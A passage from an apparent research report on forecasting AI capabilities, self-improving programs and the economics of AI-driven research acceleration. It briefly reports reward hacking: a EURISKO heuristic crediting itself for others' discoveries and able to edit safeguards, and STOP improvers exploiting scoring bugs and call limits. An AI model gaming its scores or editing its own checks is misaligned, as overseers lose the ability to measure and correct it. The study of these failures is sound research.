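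Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps might be a mirage caused by how researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises their argument that an all-or-nothing score can jump while the probability the model gives to the right answer rises smoothly. For example, if the answer to a sum has five digits, a model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it gets 33% of answers right, and at 95% it gets 77%. Steady improvement in the number of correct digits can therefore look like a new ability when researchers count only fully correct answers.

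Wei and colleagues had already found some evidence for this. On six of their tasks, small models were becoming better at predicting the correct answers while their scores stayed close to chance. They doubted that scoring explained everything, because sharp rises also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to give credit for.

Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the mirage argument directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They scored models at many points during training on two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. They measured accuracy and two continuous quantities, the probability the model gave to the right option and the Brier score, which is based on the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. On all three measures, performance took off only after the model's loss fell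 below a certain threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary.

Both sides are probably right about some tasks. When a sudden jump in scores comes from the scoring method, forecasters can get early warning by measuring partial progress. But they may get no warning from the task itself if there is a real threshold. Either way, a score near chance doesn't show that success is far off.

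A finer measure also isn't always more relevant. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that researchers should interpret a metric in light of what mastering the task requires. An accountant can't use a total with only four of its five digits right, so for that purpose the ability to add really does appear late and suddenly.

Wei and colleagues note that better training data can lower the model size at which an ability appears. Some elicitation techniques also work only above a certain scale. In one experiment, training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones, though other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design. Asking for step-by-step reasoning beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with more than about 10^23 operations. A technique that doesn't help today's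 model may therefore help the next one.

### Predicting scores from smaller models

Before training a large model, developers can predict its loss fairly well, but its scores on individual tasks are much harder to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study relating scores to loss. Scores improved along a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

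The same task could also show different trends in different experiments. CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, improved steadily in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's, which offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one group's results because the models were too similar in loss, but a trend appeared with a wider range of models. When scores on a task don't seem to improve, the reason may therefore be the choice of models compared.

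Some of the trouble comes from poor experiments on small models. Too little tuning led researchers to conclude that scaling laws are unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found a clear law in models as small as 4 million parameters, but only after trying 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With 16 combinations the law could not be estimated reliably, and with 4 it did not show up at all. Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. About 8% of settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

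Even with good tuning, small errors compound when researchers extend the loss curve to much larger models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues also rely on evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities. If they are right, a developer can predict a larger model's loss but may still have to build a model with that loss to find out what it can do.

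Researchers are trying to make better predictions of how later systems will perform on individual tasks. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio to judge how well small models' results on it will predict those of large models. Other researchers have tried more flexible curves, or predicted scores from the probability that a model gives to the right answer. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews these attempts and still describes reliable prediction as a challenge. Forecasters do better with broad averages such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the irregularities of single tasks partly cancel out.

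### When a failure is informative

A failure should change a forecast only if the forecaster had some reason to expect success. Time horizons can help quantify that expectation. For a model with a one-hour horizon, a 16-hour task is four doublings away. Models will reach a 50% success rate on such tasks in 28 months if horizons double every seven months, or in about 14 months if they double every 3.6 months, as they reportedly do now.

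One hypothesis is that performance on a type of task follows the general trend. Another is that the task contains an obstacle that general progress does not remove, so models always fail at it. METR's curve gives the chance of failure under the first hypothesis, and the table shows the resulting likelihood ratio in favour of an obstacle. The table assumes, as METR found, that a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

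| Model's time horizon | Expected success on a 16-hour task | Likelihood ratio of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8% | 1.1 |
| 4 hours | 23% | 1.3 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 2 |
| 64 hours | 77% | 4.3 |
| 256 hours | 92% | 12 |

A model with a one-hour horizon will almost certainly fail on either hypothesis, so its failure is very weak evidence for either one. The same failure by a model with a 64-hour horizon is surprising. If a model fails at five different 16-hour tasks of the same type, and the failures are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to nearly 1,500 for the 64-hour model but only about 1.6 for the one-hour model.

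Task length is a crude guide to difficulty outside software, so forecasters sometimes have to use a model's general capability instead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Failures by the top two models are more informative than failures by weak models would be. But a pass mark doesn't show how close the models came, and the 100-step example shows how quickly a near miss can turn into a pass.

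### Humanity's Last Exam and TASTE

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Phan and colleagues gave the best score as 8% in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). Lee puts the best score at release at 13.4%, for OpenAI's o3-mini, and reports 44.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 by April 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) gives a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. The tools make the comparison uneven, but every model got most of the questions wrong in early 2025, and within two years one answered nearly three-quarters of them correctly.

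MMLU scores had followed the same pattern. Lee gives 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 86.4% for GPT-4 three years later. People who write benchmarks look for questions that current models get wrong, so a low first score is partly a result of the design. TruthfulQA, for instance, used GPT-3 models to select its questions, and those models then scored no better than chance at any size. The largest Gopher model soon beat chance by more than 20 percentage points.

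Models have made much less progress at judging research proposals. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher clearly preferred one to the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and every other model was close enough to 50% to have been guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near chance, and Astra scored below it. If that result is more than bad luck, Astra can tell the proposals apart but tends to choose the ones researchers rated lower.

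Some of this failure comes from the test. Reasoning effort also matters, since Fable 5 scored only 48% at low effort. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the models' stated probabilities moved by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* argued that the researchers and the models both had too little to work with, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and could not search the web. The test also has only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, which could hide slow improvement.

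Even so, the failure is more informative than the early scores on Humanity's Last Exam were. Baig and colleagues tested models released over about ten months. At its recent pace, general capability rises by roughly 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time, but this improvement did little for scores on their task. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at long practical tasks, still scored near chance.

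AI models' research judgment is improving quickly on tasks where they see results as they work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran the experiments. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The compute advantage of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but their final scores show no such acceleration.

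In TasteVal, a bad idea soon produces a bad number, and the model can try something else. Humanity's Last Exam lacks that feedback but has an answer key, so developers can use reinforcement learning on similar questions. TASTE has neither quick feedback nor an answer key. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs, barely above chance, so human opinion would also be a noisy training signal. Whether a proposal leads to useful research may take months or years to learn. The earlier *TastyBench* tried a quicker signal, the rate at which papers gather citations. Leading models predicted that badly too, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a poor measure of which research is worth doing.

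## Can a program that rewrites itself keep getting better?

Researchers have been building programs that improve parts of themselves for more than forty years. These programs usually make quick gains and then slow down or stop. They stopped for several different reasons, and some no longer apply. This weakens the sceptical argument that AI systems that help build better AI will slow down in the same way.

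### AM and EURISKO

In 1976 Douglas Lenat completed AM, short for Automated Mathematician, as his doctoral work at Stanford. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to study the inverse of any interesting function. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. It made new concepts by altering and combining these pieces, and used other heuristics to choose which results to explore. It got from union to addition, multiplication, divisors and prime numbers.

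After AM had made about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, as Johnson reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984).

AM could change its concepts but not its heuristics. Lenat at first thought this was the problem, because he had written the heuristics for sets and AM was now working with numbers. But when he added new heuristics by hand, the share of good concepts rose only slightly. In his next program, EURISKO, he stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so that one heuristic could alter another. For example, a heuristic for generalising any successful operation could now generalise a successful heuristic.

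At first, almost all the new heuristics were useless or harmful. Lenat concludes in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM had succeeded partly by luck. Many mathematical ideas are very short in Lisp, so a small change to the code for one idea often produces the code for another. For instance, replacing "set" with "list" in AM's few-line test for a set of sets gave a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. As AM built on its own discoveries, its definitions grew to half a page, and most changes to them produced nonsense. Heuristics were even longer, and some had parts longer than a page. Lenat and Brown's later explanation, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), emphasises representation, the form in which a program stores its knowledge.

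To remedy this, Lenat split each heuristic into dozens of small labelled parts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changing heuristics began to produce useful new heuristics again. This recovery supports Lenat's explanation, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that nobody had run the follow-up experiments needed to show why AM succeeded and then failed.

### The Traveller tournaments

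EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a conventional starting fleet. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design heuristics. After about 10,000 simulated battles, it arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most human players brought about 20 ships with one huge gun each.

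That fleet won the 1981 tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of EURISKO's designs illegal or useless. Its more general heuristics still worked, and Lenat won again with a very different fleet. According to Johnson, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

EURISKO had help from Lenat, who each morning deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%. Most of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to real ships.

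The same process found loopholes in EURISKO itself. The program scored every heuristic's worth, and one new heuristic's score quickly rose almost to the maximum. Lenat found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers for valuable conjectures that other heuristics had produced. Heuristics could edit any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add, so he had to block them from editing a small part of the program. He had also hoped that EURISKO would improve the code that controlled its overall operation, but every attempt produced bugs.

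In elementary mathematics, EURISKO ran for about 500 hours and considered 1,000 new concepts. About 200 were interesting, but only 11 were valuable new heuristics, and none of those was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already found most of what such a program could reach. Haase noted in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had made superintelligent machines seem close, but no automated super-mathematicians had followed.

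### The Gödel machine

EURISKO kept changes that seemed to work, so harmful ones could get through. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would avoid this. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. But as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, the machine makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, the average score it can expect on its own goal.

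The machine works from axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its goal and what is known about its surroundings. Before it rewrites itself, it must prove that changing now is better than continuing to search, because a better rewrite might turn up later. If the axioms are true, every change it makes is an improvement as measured by its own goal.

Almost no useful change to a real AI system meets this standard. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to an AI coding agent. The tool may confuse the language model inside the agent, depending on the model's training and the task, even though it seems bound to help. A proof would have to cover the behaviour of a model with billions of parameters on every task it might be given. Some helpful changes may have no proof, because any consistent set of axioms rich enough for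 arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine could therefore search indefinitely without changing anything.

### The same loop with a strong model and a weak one

Language models made it practical to replace proof with testing. Most random edits to a long program break it, but a good model can write an edit that fits the rest of the code. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used this to make a program improve itself. They began with a short program, the improver, that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. They then applied the improver to its own code:

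I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

Here I_t is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model, which never changes. The previous improver appears twice because it is both the program doing the editing and the program being edited. The score û is the average result when an improver works on a set of practice tasks, so an improver scores higher if it is better at improving other code.

The main practice task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule selects some of the ten positions and labels each string by whether it has an odd or even number of ones there. The program receives examples, some mislabeled, and has to predict the labels of new strings.

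With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first few rounds. An improver from one of the better runs also beat the original on five tasks that weren't used to develop it. The score rose from 21% to 75% on random logic problems, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a difficult assignment problem.

With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same loop lowered the average score. Only 3 of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) produced a gain of at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often had reasonable ideas but implemented them badly, and it sometimes proposed replacing random strings in the code. A short puzzle solution could still work after such changes, but they often damaged the improver's longer code, and the damaged improver then had to carry out the next round.

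Anyone who had tried this with only GPT-3.5 would have concluded that the loop didn't work. The starting scores gave no sign that GPT-4 would do better, since GPT-3.5 began at 65% and GPT-4 at 61%. In a loop, a modest difference in the quality of edits can decide whether the program improves or gets worse. After ten rounds, a program that gets 5% better each round is 63% better, while one that gets 5% worse each round has lost 40%. A weak model's failure is therefore poor evidence about how a stronger one would do. However, the experiment used only three models and a few small tasks, and GPT-4's early gains do not show that the improvement would have continued.

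The improvers also exploited the scoring. In one early version, a program returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, and the scoring code gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000%. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce limits on how often a program could call the model, programs that exceeded the limits scored higher, so the loop selected them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

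Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to a full coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. Their Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents, which at first holds only one. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring so far.
2. The agent studies the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature for itself.
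3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent takes the benchmark, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Even low-scoring agents stay in the archive, because a change that lowers the score at first can make a later improvement possible. The line of agents that led to the best one included two temporary falls in score. The loop ran for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Useful changes included a tool for editing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and a procedure that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best.

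| Benchmark | Model inside the agent | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot (several programming languages) | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The second and third rows show an agent that evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then ran with a different model. The same changes added 40 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 10 with o3-mini, so how much a better program helps depends heavily on the model it uses.

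Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The full system did better, which is evidence that the agents' improvements made them better at improving themselves.

There are two reasons not to extrapolate the 30-point gain on SWE-bench. First, Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a very simple agent, and the final one only matched the best open-source agent they compared it with, so it was mostly catching up with human designers. Second, the model and the rules for choosing agents from the archive never changed. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether a longer run would have kept producing better agents.

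Later systems have removed some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes one, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which tries to choose agents by how productive their whole line of descendants is likely to be. This addresses a weakness in the original system, since the agent that solves coding problems best may not be the one whose descendants improve most.

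### AlphaEvolve and automated research

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, applies a similar loop to other programs instead of to itself. Language models propose edits, an automatic test scores the results, and the models then edit the best programs again. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and it also made one component of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. An AI system therefore helped build its successor, but a 1% saving would hardly speed up the next round of improvement.

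By 2026, AI agents were running longer stretches of AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) cites AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's project as an example of AI running experiments to improve AI systems step by step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives figures for two such processes.

In the first, which Anthropic repeats with every new model, Claude has to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and the result must pass fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. As with the Self-Taught Optimizer, the task stayed the same and a better model got much further. The starting code was evidently very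 inefficient, so the result doesn't mean a company could speed up its own carefully tuned training code nearly as much.

The second loop was closer to real research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method they found did not carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

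### Why these programs stall

A program that edits only the code around a language model will eventually reach the model's limits. Better tools can help the model use its existing knowledge, and repeated attempts can make up for unreliability, but neither helps much with a problem the model never solves. EURISKO had a similar limit because its methods for altering code worked only on short pieces.

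Easy changes also run out. A bare coding agent gains a lot from its first good editing tool and much less from its fifth. AM's first discoveries were a few steps from its starting concepts, and later ones required longer definitions and more failed attempts. Human researchers also run out of easy discoveries, but they can learn something new or change their approach, which AM could not do.

The third cause is flawed scoring. A loop keeps whatever scores well, so a faster loop also runs into flaws in the scoring sooner. EURISKO's credit-stealing heuristic and the accuracy of 1,000% were easy to notice. It is harder to notice that a score is too narrow, because the program does improve at what the score measures, but little at anything else.

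How many of these limits apply depends on what the loop can change. A loop can edit the code around a model, but it can also train the model further or build a successor. In *STaR*, an earlier method by Zelikman and others, a model trained on its own written reasoning when that reasoning had led to the right answer.

| What the loop changes | Example | Limit it can remove | Limits that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
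| The program around the model | Darwin Gödel Machine | Poor tools and procedures | The model's abilities |
| The model's weights (its parameters) | *STaR* | Abilities fixed at the end of the first training | The model's size and design, and the supply of problems with checkable answers |
| The whole system, by training a successor | An AI company's next model | The old model's size, design and training methods | Compute, the time each generation takes, and how well anyone can judge the result |

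Changing a system's weights can improve it a great deal when the score is reliable. Programs that played chess and Go against themselves became far better than any human, because the rules of the game determine who won. However, they improved only at playing games and did not design better learning methods.

Training a successor removes the most limits. It can also make new easy improvements available, since a stronger model can use tools and procedures that a weaker one could not. But training a leading model takes months and a great deal of hardware, whereas a developer can test a new editing tool in hours. Small trial runs need less time and hardware, but they can miss improvements that matter only at scale.

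### Will the new systems stall too?

Self-improvement could stall again because today's loops still depend on people for the parts programs have always found hardest. The successes of 2025 and 2026 mostly came on tasks with a fast automatic score. Where agents did more open-ended research, people chose the question and the scoring method, and the result worked less well outside the experiment. Anthropic itself describes a future in which progress levels off. More compute and data might not produce the judgment that distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one, and getting past that plateau might take a new idea as important as the transformer. Shortages of chips or electricity could also slow progress, however capable the models are.

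Anthropic considers this unlikely. It argues that big new ideas in AI come years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. People could keep choosing the direction while AI did nearly everything else. Anthropic adds that the models' judgment may be improving too. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive path and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because the human choice had turned out badly in every case, the figures show improvement between models but not that Claude has better judgment than its users.

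Lenat's programs stalled because they could alter only short pieces of code, whereas language models now routinely edit large programs. The Self-Taught Optimizer failed with GPT-3.5 but worked with GPT-4. Stalls caused by a fixed model or a crude way of making changes are therefore weak evidence about a loop in which each model helps to train a better one. Better models have not removed the scoring problem in the same way. It appeared in EURISKO in the early 1980s and again with GPT-4 in 2023, and a stronger model is better at finding loopholes as well as improvements. These loops are therefore most likely to keep going in areas like code speed and training efficiency, where developers can measure progress directly, and most likely to stall where nobody can quickly tell a good result from one that only looks good.

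## When would AI that improves AI make progress accelerate?

Better AI adds research ability, but each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas. Economists have a standard model of this balance, which they first used to explain why economies with many more researchers did not grow faster.

### The Jones model

In many growth models of the early 1990s, an economy with more researchers grew permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this did not fit the record of industrialised economies, and proposed a modified model. For AI, Chan and colleagues write it as

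dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, which most studies measure as algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much adding labour at any one time speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling them makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

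The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

Each time A doubles, a fixed team's growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. If β is 1 and the team's first doubling takes a year, the second takes two years and the third takes four. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies, including a 2025 report by Eth and Davidson, as evidence that software progress slows in this way when research effort stays constant.

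Companies can avoid the slowdown by hiring. If research labour grows at a steady percentage rate, A eventually does too, and the two rates have a fixed ratio:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

The ratio λ/β, called r, measures the returns to research effort. Each time research labour doubles, efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

### When AI does all the research

Full automation changes the model because research labour now depends on A. Suppose every improvement makes AI models cheaper to run. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles as well. If the improvements make training more efficient instead, the company gets better researchers, not more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that E still rises in proportion to A, though they call this assumption potentially questionable. Putting E in proportion to A gives

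growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1.

A feedback loop is therefore not enough for acceleration. When A doubles, the company has twice as much research labour, which by itself would multiply the growth rate by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Better AI adds labour whatever the two exponents are, but progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β.

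Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements are raising training efficiency. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, each doubling would take 23% longer than the last:

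| Doubling | Efficiency at the end | Time taken if λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Time taken if λ = 0.7, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | ×2 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | ×4 | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| 3rd | ×8 | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| 6th | ×64 | 1.2 months | 12.7 months |
| 9th | ×512 | 0.5 months | 23.7 months |
| All nine | | 17 months | 107 months |

In the accelerating case, nine doublings take 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. In the other case, the same nine doublings take almost nine years.

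Both columns start from today's pace, but automation could also raise the pace immediately by adding a lot of labour. Suppose research labour jumps tenfold on the day AI takes over. With λ = 0.7, progress immediately becomes five times as fast. It then slows by the same 23% per doubling, but the first eight doublings take only about 17 months, and the pace falls below today's only after that. So there could be a burst of very fast progress even if r is below 1 and progress cannot keep accelerating.

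### Why λ = 1.40 is a warning

If λ were really 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Theory normally caps λ at 1, because researchers working at the same time can at most find the sum of what each would have found alone. Other research also suggests a lower λ. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of many studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding more research effort at one time.

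The 1.40 is an average of estimates for three areas of AI from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They write in a footnote that exponents above 1 are unrealistic and that the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but they hope the ratio is still about right. There is some basis for this hope, because when efficiency and research labour both grow at steady rates, any λ and β with the same ratio fit the record equally well. We can then estimate r from the record, but not λ and β separately.

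How quickly progress accelerates, however, depends on the difference between λ and β. Halving both exponents, to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves r unchanged at about 1.39. But each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last instead of 76%, and progress takes about 32 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast. If λ is actually 1 and β is still 1.01, r is just below 1 and progress does not accelerate.

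### Estimates of r in other fields

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports both for several industries. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

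Their 2017 working paper of the same name gives values of β for each field, calculated on the assumption that λ is 1. On that assumption r is simply 1/β:

| Field | β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 |
| Companies' sales | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US economy as a whole | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |

Chips have the highest r in the table even though they need many more researchers than before. The number of transistors grew by about 35% a year while each researcher's productivity fell by about 7% a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. In the economy as a whole, productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5%. The United States therefore had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, so that fact alone is little help in predicting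 whether a loop would accelerate.

The chip industry had an r of 5 but did not explode, because people still did most of the research. Better chips helped them, but doubling the number of transistors did not double the number of chip engineers.

These figures need care when applied to AI, because Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues point out that r would be lower if only labour increased. The assumption that λ is 1 matters less, because a lower λ reduces the estimate of β in about the same proportion.

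Computer chess is closer to AI research and has unusually good data. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. They measured how much less computation each version needed to play equally well. The data include a jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to use neural networks. They estimated r at 0.825, slightly too low for a self-accelerating loop.

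Even for chess, it isn't obvious whether to count only the people who work on the best chess programs as researchers, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field the narrower group usually grows much faster because it starts so small, and faster growth in effort means a lower estimate of r. Erdil and colleagues also report that in many data sets, no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. More effort presumably does help, but data too weak to show that it does are also too weak to give a precise estimate of r.

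### Estimates of r for AI

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and output by earlier estimates of efficiency growth. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include 1.

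Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort using OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold, which implies an r of about 0.96, half the central estimate they got for language models from papers.

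Growth in compute over the same years probably biases estimates of r upwards. If measured efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, the estimated r is 1.6. But if half of that efficiency gain, counted in doublings, came from larger training runs, the true r is 0.8. This is a serious possibility, because Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that most of the gain from switching to transformers appears only at large scale. However, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might instead look for methods that work well in small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

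Other problems probably make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only the first stage of training, so they miss gains from later training and better tools. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI also leave out ideas that came from elsewhere. For example, the transformer uses shortcuts between layers, called residual connections, that draw heavily on work in computer vision. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would reduce the measured growth in research effort and raise the estimate of r.

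It is even less clear how to count improvements in intelligence. Chan and colleagues note that a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, a more capable model adds more to research than its efficiency gain suggests, and the effective r is higher. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, and an r based on growth in intelligence would be lower.

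The model may also fail when research grows this quickly. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but automation could multiply research labour many times within a few years. The equation leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so it implies that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes. Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits.

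The estimates of r don't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down. The values above 1 come from the weakest measures of research effort, and the exponents behind them are implausible. Modest errors in the data could push the values just below 1 above it. The outcome also depends heavily on how well labour can replace compute in research. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute stayed fixed, all their estimates could fall by a factor of three, to below 1.

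### Adding up the loops

The condition r > 1 applies only once AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to A. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general test that also works before then. They treat AI development as a network of links and give each link a strength, or elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They multiply the strengths of the links in each loop to get the loop's strength, then add the loops' strengths together.

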